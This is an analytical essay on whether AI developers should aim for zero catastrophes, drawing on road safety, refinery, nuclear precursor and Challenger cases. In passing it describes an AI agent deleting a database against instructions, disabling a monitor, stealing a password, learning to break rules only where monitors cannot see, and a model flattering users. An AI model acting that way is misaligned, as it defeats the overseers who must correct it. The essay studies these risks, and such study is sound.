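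Human extinction would be irreversible, and so would a lasting loss of control to AI systems that stop anyone from correcting them. The main objection is that such outcomes are speculative. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and societies have recovered from wars and plagues that killed tens of millions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations keep control of it. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

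However, Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Even if their forecast is correct, there could still be a few per cent chance of a far worse outcome, which is what the zero-catastrophe target is meant to prevent. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that irreversible outcomes are practically impossible, which is much harder than showing that they are unlikely.

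### How a small chance compounds

If a catastrophe has probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Engels and colleagues use the same formula to define a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of having kept control of AI to fall to one half. The table gives both results for several annual risks.

| Chance per year | Chance within 100 years | Half-life |
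|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 years |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 693,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 69 million years |

A risk of 1% per year might seem tolerable to a government that faces an election every four years, yet it would probably lead to a catastrophe within a century. Developers can lengthen the half-life, meaning the time until the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50%, by making each dangerous step safer or by taking such steps less often. If the danger comes from each new generation of AI systems, releasing one every two years instead of every year doubles the half-life.

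Critics can object that the risk may not stay constant, because the first few generations of powerful AI may be the most dangerous and people may then learn to build them safely. An annual risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year adds up to only about 9.5%, even if it continues forever. The years are also not independent, because the risk in each depends on the same unknown facts about how hard AI is to control. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the risk over a century is 32%, whereas a known annual risk of 0.5% would give 39%.

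These objections weaken the calculation, but they do not justify accepting a steady rate. A risk that falls by a tenth each year is what opponents of a steady rate want, and it will fall only if people act to reduce it. The risk could also rise as more companies build more capable systems.

However, compounding does not prove that the risk must be zero. An annual risk of one in a million adds up to about one in 10,000 over a century, which many people might accept in return for large benefits. The formula supports a target of practical zero, or of a risk that keeps falling, but it does not determine whether one in a million per year is strict enough or one in a billion is necessary.

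### Learning before the catastrophe

The most serious opposition is to the premise that society cannot learn from the first catastrophe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means building up the knowledge, wealth and spare capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. He criticised rules that forbid any trial of a technology until somebody can guarantee that it will cause no harm. He called this "trial without error" and argued that it makes people less safe, because they learn what is dangerous mainly by making mistakes, and because the technologies they give up, such as new medicines, would have saved lives.

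Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Resilience is the better strategy when they can't, because money spent on the wrong prediction is wasted. People cannot predict AI catastrophes well, which favours resilience, but they may not survive to recover from one, which favours anticipation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for instance, would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also argue that safety concerns already slow the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences. One example is a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a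 life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, because the developers had included among its inputs whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Another example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

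In both cases the damage was limited and someone was left to repair it. Resilience can still help meet a zero-catastrophe target. If laboratories can develop a vaccine in weeks, or if operators can disconnect a misbehaving AI system from a power grid, an event that might have been a catastrophe becomes an incident. Anyone who wants zero catastrophes should therefore want these defences as well as prevention. But resilience does not justify accepting failures that allow no recovery.

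OpenAI makes a related case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from each. In 2019 it released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months for fear of misuse. It later explained that this caution came from expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. A gradual transition also gives the public and governments time to adapt.

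OpenAI had an opportunity to learn from deployment in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company's automated tests and small trials with users had looked good. Deployment revealed the fault, though better testing might have caught it earlier. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days and afterwards changed how it tests for flattery.

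This method works if each system is only a little more dangerous than the last and if its failures become visible before they are irreversible. Christiano's condition for low stakes is similar, since it limits the damage a system can do before developers correct it. The method would not cover a model that jumps several steps in ability or causes harm inside the company before release. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in 2023, writing that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not say how it would recognise that shift, but one way is to agree on a red line or threshold in advance.

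Iterative deployment can often support a zero-catastrophe target, but the two conflict when a developer can learn more only by risking irreversible harm.

### Unbounded losses and fanaticism

Even if all three premises are true, a critic can reject the conclusion by arguing that safety is one good among several. Economists normally compare the cost of reducing a risk with the expected harm the reduction would prevent. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this comparison can fail for catastrophes.

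Weitzman's argument depends on how quickly the probability of an outcome falls as the outcome gets worse. Suppose, as economists commonly do, that an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable to people whenever their consumption falls tenfold. Suppose also that each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the one before. Each further fall then adds ten times as much to the expected value of an extra dollar as the one before, so the total is infinite. On these assumptions, people should pay almost anything now to have something left in the worst case. Weitzman called this result a "dismal theorem" because it means ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot give a definite answer.

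William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The sum is finite if the probability of extreme losses falls fast enough as the losses grow, or if losing everything counts as a finite loss. He also noted that people cross roads to buy newspapers, so they don't treat tiny chances of ruin as infinitely bad. Weitzman accepted that capping the worst loss makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. This part of his argument holds up better. For a risk with a thick enough tail, the results of a cost-benefit analysis depend mainly on assumptions about the outcomes that people understand least.

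Philosophers call the opposite danger fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of an enormous gain, or of avoiding an enormous loss, above any certain benefit of ordinary size. A fanatical government would spend its whole health budget to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, this would save an expected 0.008 lives, not counting the vast number of people who might live in the future. Fanaticism can also leave a decision-maker without guidance, because almost any action has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe and some tiny chance of preventing one. For example, AI that helped an attacker make a virus might also help doctors stop a natural pandemic.

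The charge of fanaticism is fair against anyone who demands zero probability whatever the sacrifice. It has less force against practical zero, because people can make ordinary trade-offs once the risk is below the limit. Russell's one in 100 million per year corresponds to an average of 80 deaths per year among people alive today. The case for caution also doesn't require fanaticism or depend on tiny probabilities. At the 0.1% per year implied by his other figures, the average would be eight million deaths per year, several times the number killed on the world's roads.

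### How much risk could growth justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, calculates how much risk a society might rationally take. In its simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% per year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

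If one more year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction, it is worth having as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones estimates that people in the United States currently value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

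How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but when γ is 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
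| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, a society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, it would stop using the AI after less than five years, and would accept a one-off risk of at most one in seven even in exchange for unlimited consumption. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio would be five, which is below the present value of life, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is.

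Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives, which makes people far more willing to accept the risk because they are trading years of life for years of life. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years might live another 80 with a new technology. If that person cared only about expected years of life, they would accept any chance of immediate death below 50%.

The lowest acceptable risk in the table is 2%, two million times the laxer of Russell's annual limits. The gap comes mostly from different treatments of benefits and consent. Jones asks what a society would choose if everyone shared the gains and the danger, while safety regulators set limits for people who did not choose the hazard and may gain little from it. His simple model also ignores future generations, who would lose their entire existence. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

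The model still counts against the claim that no benefit could justify any risk, and equally against complacency. In a 2025 paper, Jones estimated that spending at least 1% of national income per year on reducing AI's existential risk would be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

### Swedish roads since 1997

Vision Zero, Sweden's road safety policy, is the best-known attempt to treat zero as a direction to work in. Swedish planners assume that drivers will make mistakes and hold road designers responsible for preventing those mistakes from killing anyone. They put cable barriers between opposing lanes, replaced crossroads with roundabouts and lowered speed limits where cars meet pedestrians. The target of zero applies only to deaths and serious injuries, so the policy tolerates crashes that only damage cars.

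About 540 people died on Swedish roads in 1997. By 2013 the number had fallen to 260, the lowest since 1944, according to Global Highways' *Continued improvement in Swedish road safety* (2014). Smart City Sweden's *Deaths in traffic fewer than 200 in Sweden last year* reported that the total fell below 200 for the first time in 2021, but the government agency Transport Analysis (2025) counted 229 deaths in 2023 and 210 in 2024. Sweden still had the safest roads in the European Union in 2024, with 20 deaths per million people compared with 78 in Romania, according to EU Reporter's *Road safety statistics for 2024 show progress continues amid challenges* (2025). The EU average was 45, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics 2024*.

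Vision Zero's contribution to this decline is much harder to determine. Swedish road deaths fell by 59% in the 27 years before the policy, from about 1,300 in 1970, and by 61% in the 27 years after it. British road deaths also fell by more than half between 1997 and 2024, although Britain had no national zero target for most of that time. Safer cars and better emergency medicine helped everywhere. Vision Zero may well have kept the Swedish decline going after the easiest improvements had been made, but the totals don't show that it sped the decline up.

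In practice, Sweden pursues its target of zero by lowering the tolerable rate over time. The International Transport Forum describes interim targets for deaths, serious injuries and measures of road safety performance, which officials review every year. The first target was at most 270 deaths in 2007, but about 470 people died that year. The current target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, and Transport Analysis considers halving deaths by then realistic if present trends continue.

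Only part of Sweden's experience with road safety carries over to AI catastrophes. Swedish engineers could study hundreds of fatal crashes each year and rebuild the roads accordingly, but no one could learn from repeated extinctions in this way. The part that carries over is the design principle of expecting mistakes and building systems so that none of them is fatal.

### Zero-accident policies on building sites

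Many companies have adopted the word "zero" without the engineering behind it. Large British construction firms ran programmes with names such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero". *UK construction safety* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) tested whether these programmes reduced accidents, using four years of HSE accident data and the safety policies of major contractors. It found that people on sites with a zero policy seemed slightly more likely to suffer a serious accident. The paper called this a possible "zero paradox" and urged caution about the result.

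*Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by the accident investigation firm Neucom, includes Sherratt and Dainty's comparison of the 20 largest contractors by turnover. Based on the contractors' websites, they classified nine as having a zero policy and 11 as not having one. Between 2011 and 2015, the nine had four deaths and 214 major injuries, while the 11 had no deaths and 135 major injuries. Adjusted for turnover, that is about seven serious accidents per £1 billion of work with a zero policy and six without.

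Chance could explain the difference. If accidents are independent, these counts are consistent with anything from a 6% lower rate at the zero-policy firms to a 45% higher one. The deaths add little evidence. Firms with zero policies did about 58% of the work, so all four deaths would have happened at those firms by chance about 11% of the time. Turnover is also a rough measure of exposure, since a kilometre of tunnel and an office fit-out may cost the same but differ greatly in danger. Firms with more dangerous work may also have been keener to adopt a zero policy.

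Neucom's main objection is that a website does not show what happens on a building site. It quotes a safety director who called his own company's version of zero harm "a form of window dressing for clients". Neucom also believes that the study wrongly counted one contractor, with three deaths, among the firms with zero policies. Moving it would leave one death in that group and three among the rest. This is partly guesswork, because the study named no companies, but a result that depends on how one firm is classified is fragile. The study gives no good evidence that zero policies cause or prevent accidents. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, argue that the supporters of zero should have to produce evidence that they prevent them.

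### Zero and the reporting of failures

The more convincing complaint about zero-accident policies is that they discourage workers from reporting injuries. If a site displays the number of days since its last accident, or if managers lose a bonus when that number returns to zero, a worker with a cut hand has a reason not to report it. *What we say matters*, an article on a safety blog, describes the common charge that firms with zero targets hide incidents or manipulate their injury data. Suppose a site has 100 minor injuries a year, both before and after a zero campaign, but the number workers report falls from 90 to 45. The company's recorded injuries have halved only because workers report fewer of them, and its managers have less information about what is going wrong.

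Deaths are much harder to hide than cuts, so a firm's reported injuries may fall while its deaths stay the same. Marriott, in *Zero paradox*, blames zero harm for a pattern of this kind, because it encourages firms to count injuries instead of managing risks. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, observed that zero-target programmes may also leave some workers detached because they consider zero unattainable in a dangerous trade, though they may inspire others.

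Applying the zero target only to catastrophes removes much of this pressure. An AI company could report every wrong refund and deleted file without breaching its target, and nobody could conceal a catastrophe. The company would also have a reason to look directly for the causes of severe harm. Research on construction safety supports treating severe harm separately. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same* cites strong evidence that the ratio of minor to severe injuries is not fixed, which has led researchers to propose that severe injuries need their own prevention measures.

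Under a zero-catastrophe target, a company still has some incentive to distort the evidence about its safety. Until a catastrophe happens, the company uses risk estimates, near misses and tests for dangerous abilities to show that it is meeting the target. Koessler and colleagues described the temptation to shade risk estimates, and the same temptation applies to near misses and tests. For example, if a company must halt development when a test shows that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it has a reason to run a short test, to ask easy questions about the result, or to treat a near miss as evidence that the safeguards worked.

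Raman and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They warn against setting a threshold so low that any detectable increase in a dangerous ability counts as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason not to look for one. A small increase should lead to more testing and stronger safeguards, and only a substantial one should cross the threshold. They also want developers to report their results and uncertainties to regulators, internal review boards or auditors. Under these rules, a company loses little by finding a problem early, and somebody outside the project can notice when the company has stopped finding problems.

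## Whether frequent small failures predict rare large ones

A company that reports its problems honestly will soon have a long list of small failures. Whether the list can be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe depends on what causes small failures and what causes catastrophes.

### Three possible relations

Small and large failures may share causes. Corroded pipes and faulty valves cause both leaks and explosions at a refinery, so repairing them prevents some of each. A rising number of leaks is therefore a warning. A likely AI example is an agent that works around restrictions to finish its task. The tendency that leads it to delete a database against instructions might lead it to switch off a monitoring system if it had more access.

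Small and large failures may also have separate causes. Counting the workers who slip on wet stairs doesn't help an inspector estimate the pressure in a storage tank. An AI agent might refund the wrong customer because it misreads an account, whereas a biological attack using AI requires a malicious user and a model with dangerous knowledge. A company could eliminate wrong refunds without changing the chance of an attack.

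Suppressing small failures can let large ones build up. For much of the twentieth century, foresters in the western United States put out small fires quickly, and the undergrowth that those fires would have burned became fuel for bigger ones. Something similar could happen if developers retrain a model whenever a monitor detects it breaking a rule. The model may learn to obey the rule, or it may learn to break it only where the monitor cannot detect it. Both would reduce the number of recorded violations, so developers need tests that were not used in training to tell which the model has learned.

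All three relations can hold in one company for different kinds of failure.

### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, did much to spread the idea of shared causes. In a 1931 book he claimed that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He also blamed 88% of accidents on workers' unsafe acts, as Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* recounts. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would also reduce major injuries.

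Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Even a correct ratio would not support the managers' conclusion. If a factory has 300 stumbles for every explosion, better lighting might halve the stumbles without changing the number of explosions.

Studies disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones, using investigations at the accident sites, and found that the fatal accidents differed in both type and contributing factors. This is evidence against Heinrich's view, though the sample is small and contains no minor injuries. Other studies have found similar causes for mild and severe events.

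In the largest test, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

| Event in the previous year | Alone | Allowing for mine size and the other events |
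|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury with days lost or restricted work | 1.10 | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In Yorio and Moore's study of American mines, every kind of incident predicted deaths when taken alone, largely because bigger mines have more incidents and more deaths. After adjusting for hours worked, ordinary injuries no longer helped to predict deaths. Events without injury still did, but weakly: ten more of them raised the odds of a death by about 22%. This may be because the events that mines must report include unplanned roof falls, gas ignitions and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, all of which can kill people. These events are much more like fatal accidents than an ordinary injury such as a sprained wrist is.

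Minor and severe accidents can move in opposite directions. Lytx, which sells safety technology for vehicle fleets, found that less severe collisions increased in 2025 while the risk from more severe ones fell by 3%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Severe Collisions Decline While Distraction and Midday Risk Rise for Commercial Fleets* (2026).

### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated it. While restarting part of the plant, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The liquid formed a cloud of vapour, which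 an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All those killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some only 37 metres from the base of the stack.

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever. BP's formula counted each of the three deaths at the site in 2004 the same as any other recordable injury, such as a broken finger. BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved.

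Other figures were much worse. The number of leaks and other releases from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the company investigated only two of them as safety matters. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

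The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly improved its personal safety and took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable too. The panel found that this gave the company "a false sense of confidence" and noted that other companies also used injury rates in this way. The federal workplace regulator had made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with many injuries.

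Texas City shows that it matters a great deal which small failures a company counts, because releases and overfilled towers were a good guide to the danger there and injuries were a poor one. An AI company that judges its catastrophic risk by how often its system issues wrong refunds is like a refinery that judges its explosion risk by slips and falls. One disaster does not prove that low injury rates make explosions more likely, however, and most refineries with good injury rates never have an explosion.

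The Baker Panel also warned that people can become complacent after a long time without an accident, forgetting how their safety systems are meant to work and accepting departures from procedure. The risk of a serious accident can therefore grow while the safety record stays good. Similarly, people supervising an AI agent that almost never makes a mistake may start approving its work without reading it.

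### When one loss outweighs all the others

An average can mislead even a company that counts the right events if its losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wealth is heavy-tailed but height is not, so adding one billionaire to a full stadium could multiply the crowd's average wealth, while adding the world's tallest person would barely change its average height.

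Suppose the agent service described earlier pays an average of $100 for each of its 10,000 yearly incidents, or $1 million a year. Suppose it also has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $200 million. Its true average loss is then $3 million a year.

The company has a 91% chance of getting through its first nine years without the large failure. If it does, its recorded losses will average $1 million a year, a third of the true figure. If the failure then happens in year ten, it will cost 22 times as much as all the earlier incidents combined, and the ten-year average will rise to $21 million a year, seven times the true figure.

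More data would eventually solve the problem, but the company would need about 1,000 years of records to see ten large failures. By then it would have replaced its AI model many times, and the early records would describe systems that no longer existed.

### Copies that fail together

Calculations based on incident rates usually assume that incidents are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. This is reasonable for 10,000 human clerks, who make different mistakes on different days, but much less so for 10,000 copies of one AI model, because an input that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the rest to fail too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault disables several things at once.

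Two AI services could each perform a million tasks a day and fail, on average, once per 1,000 tasks. The first service's failures are independent, so it has about 1,000 of them every day, and almost never fewer than 900 or more than 1,100. The second works perfectly until a bad update makes every copy fail for a whole day, about once in 1,000 days, so on most days it would look far safer. Hospitals and banks could plan around the first service's steady failures, but a failure of the second could shut them all down at once. The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was a mild common-cause failure, since a single update changed how the model treated its users.

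Safeguards are also weaker when their failures share a cause. If a monitor misses one bad action in 100, and a second, independent monitor misses one in 100 of those, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, it may miss the same actions, so that one in 100 still gets past both. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore find out whether the two make the same mistakes.

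### How nuclear regulators analyse near misses

A precursor is an incident that completes some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors systematically since 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how likely each event was to lead to reactor core damage.

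Analysts start with reports that plant operators file about faults and disturbances. The NRC received 165 such reports for 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Initial screening left 24 of them for closer study.

The analysts next use a computer model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that would damage its core. They mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave everything else at its normal probability of failing, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC calls the result a conditional core damage probability.

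Suppose a plant loses power from the grid and has two back-up generators, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing (all the figures in this example are invented). If both failed, operators would have a nine-in-ten chance of restoring power before the core was damaged. If the generators fail independently, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000

If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, stops both generators, the probability of core damage rises 11-fold, to about one in 9,000.

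For a hidden fault, such as a generator that would have failed if needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They also check whether other equipment was out of service at the same time, because faults that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

Finally, the NRC compares each result with a threshold. A hidden fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. The threshold for a sudden disturbance is also one in a million, but it is higher at some plants. A loss of grid power at the South Texas plant in July 2024 counted as a precursor, with a result of four in a million. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a higher result, six in a million, but did not count because that plant's threshold is 18 in a million. Nine of the 24 events qualified, and inspectors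 found a tenth precursor that no operator had reported.

Adding up these probabilities measures the danger much better than counting events does. The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two was about 67 times as dangerous as each of the others. Both were losses of grid power, which disable everything that depends on the grid and leave the plant relying on its back-up generators.

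The method's result is only as good as the plant model, and it leaves out any sequence of failures that nobody has thought of. But the method lets a regulator learn about meltdowns from years in which none occurred.

### A precursor calculation for AI

Suppose AI companies report 200 serious incidents in a year, and analysts judge that each had a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one would have become a catastrophe is

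1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If every year were similar, the chance would be about 18% over a decade.

To arrive at a figure such as one in 10,000, analysts would have to estimate the chance of each remaining step between the incident and a catastrophe. Suppose an agent obtained a password it should not have had, and someone happened to stop it. For such an incident to become a catastrophe, an automated monitor would have to miss the theft (one chance in 20), staff would have to fail to notice in time (one in ten), and the agent would have to use the password to do something irreversible (one in 50). These invented figures multiply to one in 10,000. But if the monitor runs on a copy of the agent's model and misses half of such thefts, the result is one in 1,000, and 200 such incidents a year would imply a yearly risk of catastrophe of 18% instead of 2%.

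The incidents would not be equally dangerous. If 199 of them each had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other had a one-in-50 chance, the yearly risk of catastrophe would still be about 2%. A company that eliminated the 199 could report a 99.5% drop in incidents after removing only about 1% of the risk.

Nobody can yet properly calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from smaller incidents. Analysts would first need reasonably complete reports of incidents and near misses, including those that happen inside AI companies before a model's release. They would also need an agreed account of how each kind of catastrophe could unfold. Nuclear engineers have one well-defined disaster to model, core damage, in plants whose designs change slowly, while AI analysts would have to model several disasters in systems that change every few months. They would then have to measure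 how often safeguards fail, both individually and together. For deliberate misuse, they would also have to estimate how many people will attempt it and how skilled they are.

Until those measurements exist, experts can only guess how likely an incident is to lead to a catastrophe. If their guesses for a typical incident range from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the yearly risk from 200 incidents could be anywhere from 18% to 0.02%. That range is too wide to show whether a company is meeting a zero-catastrophe target. The method could still help rank incidents, because experts who disagree about absolute probabilities may well agree that a stolen password for a power grid deserves more attention than 1,000 wrong refunds.

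### What AI incident databases count

The public record of AI incidents is a poor starting point for this kind of analysis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that experts had not agreed on a definition of "incident" by July of that year.

The public AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, records events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to a harm or near harm. It classifies dangers that have not yet led to such an event separately, as "issues" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). An analyst of precursors would want both incidents and issues, since an unexploited security flaw resembles the hidden faults that the NRC looks for in reactors.

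The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Until 2022 it recorded fewer than 100 a year. Human editors review each submission, which improves quality, but coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME that the rise partly reflects closer press attention. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

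The 55% increase in one year therefore does not show that AI became more dangerous. If people used AI three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, for example, recorded incidents per use roughly halved.

Even with good data on use, someone would have to choose the denominator for the incident rate. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* shows how much this choice matters in medicine. Suppose AI contributes to 20 injuries in a hospital system where it runs during a million patient visits, but doctors act on its advice in only 10,000 of them (invented figures). The rate is either one injury per 50,000 visits, which the hospital would presumably prefer to publicize, or one per 500 uses of the advice.

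Incident counts also depend on how incidents are collected. The OECD's automated monitor gathers them from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor also lists "hazards", which have not yet caused harm. One of these entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, covers a company's published assessment of risks from an unreleased model. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classifies it as a hazard because the model could plausibly lead to harm. Such an entry may be worth reading, but a company that publishes its concerns should not look more dangerous than one that does not.

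The main difficulty with individual incidents is missing detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of practice, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of incidents is unavoidable. Precursor analysis requires knowing what failed and which safeguards remained. News stories rarely include this information, partly because the evidence is in companies' private logs.

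The databases are better suited to showing what kinds of failure occur. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database's statistics, but still draws lessons from the database by comparing incidents in which companies responded with similar ones in which they didn't. Safety researchers could use the same records to find possible precursors and then ask the companies involved for details.

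Companies may not disclose their incidents when asked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare. It contrasts this with transport, where investigative boards look for the root causes of accidents and regulators use the findings to set safety rules. A similar board for AI would need the power to demand a company's logs after a near miss, when there are no victims to press for an inquiry.

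## How tolerated failures become the new standard

Even an investigator with access to every log would learn little from a company whose staff had stopped seeing near misses as unusual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch a shuttle with a fault that its engineers had known about for years. People come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed.

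### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a back-up, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage either.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas unexpectedly burned more than a millimetre off a primary ring. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, analysed the damage and ran tests, which suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much material and still seal the joint. When more rings came back damaged, the engineers compared them with the test results and with earlier flights, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. In 1985 gas got past the primary ring on some flights, and on one it damaged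 the back-up too. NASA formally restricted launches, then waived the restriction for every flight up to Challenger.

The standard had therefore slipped from no damage, to damage within a tested limit, to any damage as long as the back-up held. Vaughan found the same sequence at each stage. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk. When the shuttle then flew and returned safely, they included that flight in the evidence for the next review.

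Vaughan found that most of NASA's managers followed the agency's procedures, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found little wrong. Each decision was a small step from the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to their schedule. Schedules and tight budgets mattered mainly because they shaped what everybody regarded as normal.

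The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, because cold stiffened the rings. NASA managers objected that nobody had set such a limit before, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The debate had focused on the flights with damaged rings, where the damage showed no clear link to temperature. The link became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the flights without ring damage. Rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

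### What 24 safe flights could prove

NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had burned only a third of the way into a ring. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, replied in an appendix to its report that the rings should not have burned at all, so the burning was a clue that something was wrong. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared relying on the earlier flights to surviving one shot of Russian roulette and taking that as evidence that the next is safe.

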